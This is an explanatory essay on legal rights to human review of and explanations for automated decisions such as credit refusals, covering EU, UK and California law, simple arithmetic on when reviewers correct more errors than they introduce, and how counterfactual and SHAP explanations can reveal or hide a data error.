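# Human review of automated decisions, and compliance with explanation duties in form only

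## The legal right to human review and to an explanation

Human review of an automated decision means that a person examines a decision that an algorithm made or largely determined. Lenders use such algorithms to grant and refuse credit, employers to sort applicants and discipline staff, and public bodies to award benefits. Legislators, first in France in 1978 and later across the EU, in Britain and in California, have responded by giving the people affected the right to have a human look at their case and the right to an explanation of how the system reached its result. The laws differ considerably in who can claim these rights, when, and from whom.

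Suppose a woman applies for a €5,000 loan on a lender's website. The lender's software requests her score from a credit bureau, the score falls below the lender's threshold, and a minute later her screen shows a refusal. No employee has seen the application. From here on, she is the affected person and the lender is the deciding organisation, because it uses the system and is responsible for the decision even though another company computed the score. She suspects a mistake, perhaps that the bureau's records still show a debt she paid off years ago. She wants to know why the lender turned her down, and she wants somebody who can change the decision to review it.

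### When the review happens, and who receives the explanation

The lender could have an employee check each refusal before it goes out, or let the software decide alone and have an employee look again when an applicant complains. Policy documents tend to call both "human oversight", but they differ in law. Under EU data protection law, a decision is not solely automated if an employee takes a real part in it before it takes effect. The applicant then has no specific right to demand a review afterwards, because that right applies only to solely automated decisions. Rubber-stamping, where an employee merely approves whatever the software proposes, should not remove this right, but the applicant cannot tell from outside whether it happened.

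Reviewing decisions beforehand covers everyone, including people who would never complain, but the reviewer usually has only the file that the software had. A review on request reaches only those who ask for one, but they can bring new evidence, such as a receipt showing that they paid an old debt.

Explanations also have two audiences. The applicant needs reasons that she can dispute or act on. The reviewer needs to know how the software produced the score, what it left out and how often such scores are wrong. A letter citing "insufficient credit history" might discharge a duty to the applicant without helping the reviewer. A technical manual could help the reviewer but never reach the applicant. Most of the laws below serve only one of these audiences.

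### What the GDPR provides

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, separates three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effects must be serious enough. The loan refusal looks like a clear example, and Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Most litigation has been about the meaning of "solely" and whether a credit bureau's score can itself count as the decision.

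The EU's data protection authorities read Article 22(1) as a prohibition. On that reading, a lender breaks the law by refusing people automatically without a permitted ground, even if nobody objects. Article 22(2) lists three grounds: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Our lender would probably rely on the contract ground, and would then have to show that automation was necessary and not just cheaper.

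When an organisation relies on contract or consent to make an automated decision, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least three things: human intervention, a chance for the person to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. This is the right to review on request. The article does not specify which documents the reviewer must see, whether the reviewer must understand the score, or whether the reviewer must make a fresh decision from the underlying file or may simply check that the software ran properly. Article 12 gives the organisation one month to act on the request, which it can extend by two more. Article 22(3) does not cover decisions that a statute authorises. If an algorithm stops somebody's benefit under national law, that law sets the safeguards.

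The duties to inform stand elsewhere, in Articles 13 to 15. All three require the organisation to disclose that it uses automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and likely consequences for the person. They differ in timing:

- Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person herself, so the applicant should get this information as she fills in the form.
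- Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else, such as a credit bureau, and allows up to a month.
- Article 15 applies whenever she asks.

Only an Article 15 request can reliably follow the refusal. Rijo notes that such a request is also how most people learn that an automated decision took place. None of the three articles concerns the reviewer.

### Origins, and the dispute over a right to explanation

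These rules are older than online lending. Rijo traces them to the French data protection law of 6 January 1978, which restricted decisions based on an automated assessment of human behaviour. Article 3 of the same law gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results others used against them. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 24 October 1995 turned the French restriction into a general right not to be subject to solely automated decisions (Article 15). A separate article on access to data gave people a right to learn the "logic involved". The directive's safeguards for contracts mentioned arrangements for people to give their point of view. The GDPR, adopted on 27 April 2016, explicitly added human intervention and the right to contest a decision.

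Academics soon disagreed about whether the GDPR had also created a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it had. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in their 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in recital 71, and recitals are not legally binding. The European Parliament had wanted to include an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the negotiators left it out of Article 22. The three also argued that because Article 13 requires organisations to provide information about the "logic involved" before any decision exists, this information can only describe how the system works in general. Since Article 15 uses the same words, they argued, it should have the same meaning.

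Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered later that year that information is "meaningful" only if it is meaningful to the person who receives it, and that she needs it to use her right to contest the decision. A request under Article 15 may come after the decision, when facts about her own case exist and the organisation can supply them. They also doubted that explaining a system can be clearly separated from explaining its output. Anyone who has a simple scoring formula and its inputs, for example, can reconstruct the result.

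On the narrow reading, the lender need only tell the loan applicant that its model considers income, existing debts and payment history. On the broad reading, it has to tell her something about her own income, debts and payment history, which would reveal the paid-off debt. The Court of Justice of the EU considered the phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

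### Later laws in the EU, Britain and California

Legislators have since added rules for particular sectors and technologies. Several of these rules drop the word "solely", so their protection applies even when a human signs off on the decision.

| Law and starting date | What triggers it | Human review | Explanation or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Art. 22(3); 25 May 2018 | Solely automated decision under contract or consent | On request, from the deciding organisation | None in this article |
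| GDPR Arts. 13–15; 25 May 2018 | Solely automated decision | None | Logic, significance and consequences, to the person, at collection and on request |
| AI Act Arts. 14 and 26; 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III | Use of a high-risk AI system | During use, by trained staff | Mainly to the reviewer |
| AI Act Art. 86; 2 August 2026 on its wording | Significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | None | Role of the system and main elements of the decision, to the person, on request |
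| Consumer Credit Directive Art. 18(8); 20 November 2026 | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | On request, from the creditor | To the consumer, on request |
| Platform Work Directive Art. 11; national laws due 2 December 2026 | Decision that an automated system takes or supports | On request, with a reply within two weeks | To the worker; written reasons for serious decisions |
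| UK GDPR Arts. 22A–22D; 5 February 2026 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | On request, from the deciding organisation | Information about the decision, to the person |
| California privacy rules; 1 January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Appeal to a human, as one alternative to an opt-out | Notice before use; logic and outcome on request |
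| California SB 947; 1 July 2027 | Employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | Before the employer acts | Notice afterwards; description of data on request |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to addressing the reviewer's side of the problem. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other information shows it to be wrong. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,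 training and authority. For most Annex III systems, the organisation must also tell people that it is using one to make or help make decisions about them. But neither article gives those people a right to demand a review.

Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation but not to a review. If such a decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain from the deciding organisation "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organisation need only have based its decision on the system's output, so she has this right even if an employee was involved. The article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right.

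For consumer loans, Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive covers every creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan. If the creditor used automated processing and refuses the loan, it must tell her that she can ask for a human assessment. Of the provisions discussed here, this one fits the €5,000 loan best, because it provides both an explanation and a review and applies whether or not an employee glanced at the file first. Because it is in a directive, she enforces it through her own country's legislation.

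The Platform Work Directive, which covers couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps, is even more detailed. Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and to a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the reasons. If the platform suspends an account or withholds pay, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must send a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Article 10 also requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close an account, so these especially harmful decisions get human review both when they are made and afterwards, if the worker requests it.

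Britain has loosened the restriction on automated decisions but kept the right to human review. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A British lender no longer needs a contract, a statute or consent to refuse people automatically, and the old kind of restriction survives mainly for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. In exchange, anyone subject to a significant decision taken without "meaningful human involvement" must be given information about it and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act includes the word "meaningful" in the statute, whereas the EU has it only in guidance and case law, and lets ministers specify by regulation what does and does not qualify.

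California's privacy regulator has gone furthest in defining what counts as human involvement. Under its rules on "automated decisionmaking technology", a human is involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the result. A business without such a person must give notice before it uses the technology, explain the logic and outcome on request, and let people opt out. In many cases it doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The loan applicant might gain little from these rules, because California's privacy statute exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law.

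SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal at work. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an essay that draws on law firms' readings of the bill, employers may not rely solely on an automated system. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must do more than agree with its output and must corroborate it with other material, such as personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. Employers may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Enforcement is weaker, since penalties are capped at $500 per violation and workers cannot sue. Workers also learn of the system only after the employer has used it. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required advance notice, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

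### What is still changing in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The European Parliament approved the part on the AI Act in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press notice, 2026), and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The duties for Annex III systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

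It is less clear whether Article 86 was postponed with them. The Commission's proposal postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the oversight duties and the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, which would mean the right is in force but covers no systems. An applicant who wants an answer before December 2027 would do better to rely on consumer credit law or the GDPR.

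The GDPR part is still under negotiation. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 to list the conditions under which solely automated decisions "may" take place. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also settle, in the lender's favour, whether automation can be "necessary" for a contract when a human could have taken the same decision.

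The Council's first compromise draft dropped the change to Article 22, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft*. By April, part of the change had returned. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains the next draft, which keeps the prohibition and its exceptions but adopts the Commission's looser view of contractual necessity in recital 38. The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), contains the same recital and adds that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. All the drafts keep the right to obtain human intervention. But if the looser test becomes law, lenders will find it easier to justify making the initial decision without a human, and more will depend on the review that follows.

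The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that EU ambassadors had agreed its final mandate on 21 October 2026. The mandate probably keeps the June wording on Article 22. White mentions no change to the article in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The late amendments that Rijo (2026) describes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* concerned trade secrets and a report on the burden for small companies.

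A less conspicuous change in the June draft could matter as much to the loan applicant. It would let organisations refuse a request, or charge for it, if they can demonstrate an "abusive intention". Access requests under Article 15 are her main route to an explanation under the GDPR. EDRi asked legislators to state that a broad or exploratory request is not abusive, since people cannot know beforehand what an organisation holds about them. Turki notes in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a file on the package by the German outlet netzpolitik.org, that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Turki also reports that the European Trade Union Institute concluded in a study that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data protection rights.

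National leaders had asked for agreement on the whole package by the end of 2026, but the Council and Parliament will miss that deadline. Their talks can begin only once Parliament has its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that position in February 2027. Until a new law takes effect, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

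## What a reviewer needs in order to correct a wrong decision

Article 22(3) of the GDPR leaves open what the reviewer must know about the loan applicant's score and, as Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, observe, guidance on the article does not specify how to carry out the review either. Suppose the lender gives the reviewer the applicant's score, the threshold and nothing else. A short argument suggests that this review cannot protect her:

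1. Review protects people from wrong decisions only if the reviewer reverses wrong decisions more readily than right ones.
2. To do so, the reviewer needs information beyond the output under review.
3. A reviewer who has only the score has no such information.

A refusal is wrong here if it should have been an approval, given the true facts about the applicant and the standard the lender is supposed to apply. The argument is largely sound, but its first premise requires too little and its third is slightly too strong, as simple arithmetic shows.

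### Counting corrections and new mistakes

Take N decisions, of which a share e are wrong. The reviewer reverses a wrong decision with probability c and a right one with probability f. Review then corrects Nec decisions and spoils N(1 − e)f, so the net number of corrections is

N[ec − (1 − e)f].

The override rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes, is

r = ec + (1 − e)f.

The two probabilities need separate names because a general willingness to disagree with the system raises both. For the same reason, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which reports three studies of people working with AI predictions, recommends measuring responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

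Now let three reviewers each look at 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong (e = 0.10). The figures are invented.

| Reviewer | c | f | Wrong refusals fixed | Right refusals spoiled | Net corrections | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Uninformed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 45 | −40 | 5% |
| Informed | 0.60 | 0.02 | 60 | 18 | +42 | 7.8% |

The uninformed reviewer, who cannot tell wrong refusals from right ones, does more damage than one who upholds every refusal. With e = 0.10, right refusals outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so random reversals mostly hit right ones. Review therefore removes more mistakes than it adds only if c is more than nine times f, which makes the first premise, that c exceeds f, too weak.

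Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove the general result for yes-or-no decisions. If a system is right more than half the time, each override by a person who cannot tell its correct recommendations from its wrong ones lowers expected accuracy. In their example, the system is right 70% of the time and the person overrides 30% of its recommendations, which lowers expected accuracy to 58%. With the same number of overrides, accuracy would be 100% if the person overrode only wrong recommendations and 40% if they overrode only correct ones.

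Simple counting treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad, which many people would reject, especially when the refusal concerns a benefit that somebody lives on. If a wrongful refusal counts w times as much, the uninformed reviewer breaks even when 5w = 45, that is, when w = 9. In general, the break-even weight is (1 − e)/e whenever c = f. But a higher weight doesn't justify uninformed review, because at any weight above nine, reversing more refusals at random would do still more good, and the lender ought to approve all 1,000 applicants and dispense with the reviewer.

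The lender probably considers a wrongful approval worse than a wrongful refusal, because the approval can cost it most of the €5,000 and the refusal costs it only the profit on the loan. If it considers a wrongful approval more than about 3.3 times as bad (60 divided by 18), even the informed reviewer leaves it worse off overall. An organisation can therefore have a financial reason to prefer a rubber stamp to a good reviewer.

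The break-even weight also depends on who asks for a review. If people with a genuine grievance complain more often than others, wrong refusals might make up 40% of the requests instead of 10%, and the weight drops from 9 to 1.5. But applicants can only judge whether they have a genuine grievance if they have some idea of why the lender refused them. Edwards and Veale (2018) point out in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that a person turned down by a credit-scoring algorithm cannot easily find out whether somebody entered her data wrongly.

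### What an override rate can reveal

A deciding organisation can count its overrides without knowing which of them were right. That count puts a ceiling on how many errors its reviewers catch. Since (1 − e)f cannot be negative, r must be at least ec, and so

c ≤ r/e.

The number of overrides limits how many mistakes reviewers can correct, and they reach that limit only when every override corrects a mistake. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same limit in terms of accuracy. If reviewers override a share r of decisions, and r is smaller than the system's error rate, review can raise the system's accuracy by at most r.

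If the lender's reviewers change 1% of refusals and 10% of refusals are wrong, they correct at most one wrong refusal in ten, however careful they are. This limit also provides a check on what organisations tell regulators. A lender that reports a 1% override rate and claims that its reviewers catch at least half of all wrong refusals implies that no more than 2% of its refusals are wrong. It should be able to produce evidence for that.

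A high override rate proves much less. At a rate of 5%, c can be at most 50%, but the uninformed reviewer in the table also overrides 5% and catches only one wrong refusal in twenty. Once r reaches e, the bound allows any value of c. The error rate e is also hard to measure, because the lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. To estimate it, the lender would have to investigate a random sample of refusals thoroughly, or grant some of the loans and see whether they are repaid.

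### What the reviewer has to know

The third premise is too strong because a score contains more information than a yes or no. If the threshold is 600, a small error in the records is more likely to have changed the result for an applicant who scored 598 than for one who scored 420. If 200 of the 1,000 refusals are near misses, and these include 60 of the 100 wrong ones, a reviewer who approves every near miss makes 60 corrections and 140 new mistakes. That gives a c of 0.60, the same as the informed reviewer's, and an f of about 0.16. The lender could have had the same outcome without a reviewer by lowering its threshold. So a score lets the reviewer distinguish between applicants to some extent, but only in ways that the lender could have programmed in.

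The reviewer therefore needs information that bears on whether the decision was right and that the score does not already contain. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) turn this into a statistical test of whether a person's judgement still helps to predict the outcome among cases that an algorithm cannot distinguish. If it doesn't, the person adds nothing that an algorithm could not extract from the same data. The second premise corresponds to a special case of the test, in which only the algorithm's own prediction is held constant.

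The researchers applied the test to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, for whom there is a standard risk score with nine inputs. They matched pairs of patients with nearly identical inputs, randomly swapped the physicians' decisions within pairs, and repeated this many times. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, the swapped decisions would have fitted the patients' outcomes about as well as the real ones. The real decisions fitted better, so the physicians were evidently using other information, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were.

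This matters for review because a person who is less accurate than the software may still have something to contribute. A loan officer may predict defaults worse than the software but know that a particular debt no longer exists. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, likewise find that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgement improves predictions for specific cases, which can be identified in advance. Neither result guarantees good review, since the person or the procedure still has to combine the two sources of information well. To assess this, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the best possible combination of the person's own prediction and the system's recommendation as its benchmark.

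Relevant information also has to be noticeable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats oversight as a signal detection task, a term from psychology for picking out a faint signal from background noise. In those terms, c is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Badly designed interfaces, too little time and poor training all make signs of error harder to notice, so a reviewer can miss the decisive receipt even when the lender has put it in the file.

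Finally, the reviewer needs a standard for what counts as wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment system whose provider sets a minimum selection rate for minority groups. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which signals unfairness by the provider's standard, but the difference is only one person. It is unclear whether that standard binds the employer's reviewer, who may have to use discretion. Two reviewers with the same information could therefore disagree about whether the selection needs correcting.

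### Policies that take capable reviewers for granted

Legislators have mostly assumed that reviewers can do this work. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 documents to see what they ask of the humans involved. Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed up academic articles and news stories, and gathered manuals, policies and court cases on two controversial groups of American risk scores. One group is used in criminal justice; the other consists of a single tool that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. Green then sorted the documents by the central principle each one emphasises:

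- Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Twelve explicitly include a right to human intervention after the decision.
- Fourteen insist that a human keeps discretion over the result. Ten of these concern the American risk scores.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but between them they expect the reviewer to have authority to disagree, to understand how the algorithm works, and to weigh all the relevant information without depending on its output.

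The numbers describe Green's collection, which is not a representative sample of the world's laws. Green included a quarter of the documents because two groups of tools had attracted criticism, and the survey predates the final AI Act and most of the newer laws in Britain and California. The critique depends much less on the counts than on whether people can do what the documents require of them.

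Green concludes from the experimental and field research that reviewers mostly cannot correct wrong decisions. People defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to verify it. When they depart from it, they tend to do so in the wrong cases, which in the terms used above means that c is too low relative to f. On Green's reading, explanations have not fixed this and sometimes increase trust in wrong outputs. Green also cites contrary evidence from an evaluation of the Allegheny tool, in which staff overrode many of its errors.

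The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge offered an older explanation for these findings in 1983. Organisations usually automate a task because they believe the machine does it better, and then ask the people it outperformed to check its work, which she called "an impossible task". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, quotes her at length and lists the belief that operators can do the task among a dozen or so flawed assumptions about oversight. But Bainbridge's point applies most directly to a person monitoring the same data as the machine. The emergency physicians were less accurate than the score but had information that the score didn't include, so a reviewer can correct some of a system's mistakes without outperforming it overall.

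The EDPS also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Only access to information enables a reviewer to tell wrong decisions from right ones, but a well-informed reviewer may still change nothing without the other three.

Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes bad systems acceptable. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it defended using the algorithm by calling it a mere "second opinion" subject to human review. In Detroit, police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy work by the investigators responsible for reviewing matches, although the chief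 admitted that the system misidentified people 96% of the time.

Several of the guidance documents in Green's survey warn that if humans agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should treat its decisions as solely automated. This is a reasonable way to detect rubber-stamping, but the advice looks especially doubtful given the arithmetic. An organisation could respond by telling its reviewers to disagree more, without giving them any new information, which would move them from the first row of the table to the second. Green would rather have agencies justify an algorithm publicly, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

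### Deciding the case afresh

The argument so far has been about a reviewer who checks a model's output. It doesn't seem to apply at all to a reviewer who makes a fresh decision, because that requires the applicant's file but not an explanation of the model. Green himself remarks that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one's own.

Some cases fit this objection well. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who missed out on federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. One conscientious person looked into the result and found that the check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody had to understand the software to correct the mistake. The same would be true of a benefits claim that depended on whether someone's income was below a fixed limit, since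 a caseworker could check the payslips.

Whether a fresh decision helps in general depends on how good the reviewer is. Say the reviewer decides correctly with probability a, regardless of whether the system did. Then c = a and f = 1 − a, and the formula for net corrections reduces to

N[a − (1 − e)].

The fresh decision is an improvement only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on the cases under review. With e = 0.10, a reviewer who is right 85% of the time corrects 85 wrong refusals per 1,000 but also reverses 135 right ones. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time corrects 95 and reverses 45. A loan officer with the same file as the software would struggle to predict who will repay with 95% accuracy without new evidence, such as the receipt for the old debt. A cautious reviewer who reverses a refusal only on clear evidence of a mistake can also keep f low.

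The file also has to contain the records needed to find a mistake. The lender's file may hold only the bureau's score and not the records behind it. In that case, a lender's employee could conscientiously decide the case anew and still reproduce the bureau's mistake. In a 2022 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Mireille Hildebrandt discusses an article by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale on how earlier automated steps shape the choices left to whoever makes the final decision.

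A reviewer who has already seen the system's answer does not make a fresh decision. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked factual claims with an AI assistant. Showing them the evidence without the assistant's verdict was the only form of help that improved their accuracy when the assistant was right without harming it when the assistant was wrong.

A reviewer who decides afresh has less need for an explanation of the model, but still relies on the applicant, who needs reasons as much as before. The applicant has to know that the old debt counted against her before she can think of sending the receipt. Lyons and colleagues draw on a related distinction in earlier work between "recourse" and "appeal". Recourse means telling a person what to change so that the system will decide differently next time, on the assumption that it decided correctly. An appeal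 is for decisions that used faulty or incomplete data. An applicant who has already paid her debts needs an appeal, because advice to reduce them would be useless to her.

### Being heard by someone who can answer

Not everyone thinks the purpose of review is to reduce errors. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends a form of individual justice in which each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from previous cases, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. Scoring systems work by generalising from previous cases. On this view, a refusal could be statistically well founded, because most people with the applicant's record do default, and still do her an injustice that a more accurate system would not remedy.

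New York City stopped John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing. He and others sued, and the US Supreme Court ruled for them in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). *contestability and law*, a set of university lecture slides, quotes the judgment, which calls the "opportunity to be heard" the fundamental requirement of due process. The Court required a hearing before payments stopped, with advance notice of the reasons, a chance to answer them in person, and an impartial decision-maker who would state the grounds for the decision.

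Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court took a more calculating approach and allowed the government to end disability benefits without a prior hearing of that kind. It weighed the person's interest in the benefit, the risk that existing procedures would wrongly take it away, the probable value of additional safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost. In the arithmetic of review, the risk of error corresponds to e, the value of a further safeguard to the person is roughly ec, and the spoiled decisions and reviewers' salaries count on the government's side.

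In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) draw on due process to argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems. If being heard has value in itself, a review might be worth having even if it has no effect on accuracy, and a review without understandable reasons would still give people something.

I would be easy, though, to get this value too cheaply.

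A reviewer who listens politely but does not know what counted against the applicant cannot respond to what she says, and one who never changes a result is not really hearing her case. The hearing in *Goldberg* was meaningful because the person knew the city's reasons and somebody with authority had to address them. Review for the sake of dignity needs reasons that the applicant and the reviewer can both discuss, and a real possibility that the discussion will change the outcome. It may not need a technical account of the model, or even to correct more mistakes than it introduces.

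People who could design such procedures have not agreed on which purpose the procedures serve. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on its proposed AI ethics framework, and found no consensus on what contestability is beyond a shared view that it protects individuals. Most of the submissions came from academia and business, so they are little evidence of what people affected by these decisions want.

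### Human deciders make mistakes too

Huq raises a different objection, that the argument holds algorithms to a standard people do not meet. Human minds are also opaque, and a loan officer's stated reasons for a refusal may not be the actual ones. Huq examines four possible justifications for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the person's interest in participating and receiving reasons, the need for reasoned and individualised state action, and harmful effects on others. Huq argues that none of them supports a general right, and proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court.

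Human decisions can be less accurate than automated ones. Huq cites Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave in to community pressure and abandoned a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. The city went back to human choices, which had a far lower hit rate. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers want to require a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care, transport and finance.

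Much of this is compatible with the argument about review. The formula measures whether adding a particular reviewer to a particular system removes more mistakes than it creates. It does not assume that people decide better than machines, and it applies equally to a supervisor who reviews a human loan officer. It also partly supports Huq, because money spent on a better system may achieve more than money spent on reviewers. In the example, halving the share of wrong refusals without wrongly approving more people would spare 50 applicants, while the informed reviewer produces a net gain of 42.

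Calibration is a property of a system over many cases. A credit model is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it assigns a 10% risk of default do default. If one applicant's record wrongly lists a paid-off debt as unpaid, the error makes no visible difference to that figure. A court could find the model perfectly calibrated, and she would still be without her loan. To find the error, someone has to look at her record.

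## What an explanation can show about whether a decision is wrong

Reviewers need information that the score does not already contain, and applicants need reasons that they can dispute. Explanation software is supposed to help with both. We can see how far it helps by imagining that the lender uses a score simple enough to calculate by hand. Every applicant starts with 530 points, gains 2 for each €1,000 of annual income, and loses 40 for each missed payment on record. The lender approves anyone who reaches 600.

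The loan applicant earns €40,000. She has never missed a payment, but the credit bureau has recorded one by mistake. Her score is 530 + 80 − 40 = 570, so the lender refuses her. With a correct record she would have scored 610 and got the loan.

### How the software produces an explanation

A counterfactual explanation tells her what would have had to be different for the lender to approve her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Its appeal is that a lender can give one without revealing how its model works. The software searches for the smallest change v to her recorded inputs x that flips the decision:

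minimise ‖v‖ subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x).

She is 30 points short. Another €15,000 of income would close the gap exactly, and removing the missed payment would close it with 10 points to spare. The software reports the smaller change, and which one is smaller depends on how it compares euros with missed payments. A common method is to divide each change by the standard deviation of that input among applicants. If the standard deviations are €20,000 and 0.5 missed payments, the income change counts as 0.75 and the payment change as 2. The software then tells her that she would have been approved with an income of €55,000, which is true but gives her no hint of the mistake. If the standard deviation of missed payments is 2 instead, the payment change counts as only 0.5. The software then tells her that she would have been approved with no missed payments, and she calls the bureau.

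Designers of counterfactual explanations often exclude changes that a person cannot make, such as being three years younger, because they are useless as advice. An applicant cannot undo a past missed payment either, so if the missed payment was recorded by mistake, this filter would remove the one counterfactual that reveals the error. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe the same conflict for characteristics such as race and age. An appeal often depends on things that a person can't change, even though advice on recourse has to leave them out.

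Feature attribution lists how much each input raised or lowered the score. LIME, a widely used method, generates artificial applicants similar to the real one, runs them through the model, and fits a linear formula to the results. Here it would recover the lender's own weights of plus 2 per €1,000 and minus 40 per missed payment.

Shapley values, which come from game theory and which most people compute with a method called SHAP, start from the average score and divide the difference between that and the applicant's score among the inputs. Suppose the average applicant earns €45,000 and has 0.25 missed payments, which gives an average score of 610. Replacing the average income with hers lowers the score to 600, and replacing the average number of missed payments with hers lowers it to 570. Her income therefore contributes −10 and her payment record −30. In more complicated models the order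 of the replacements matters, so the method averages over all possible orders. With d inputs, the contribution of input j is

φ(j) = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have her values.

An applicant who knows she has never missed a payment would spot the error in an explanation that lists "Missed payments: −30", but a reviewer whose file also shows one missed payment would not.

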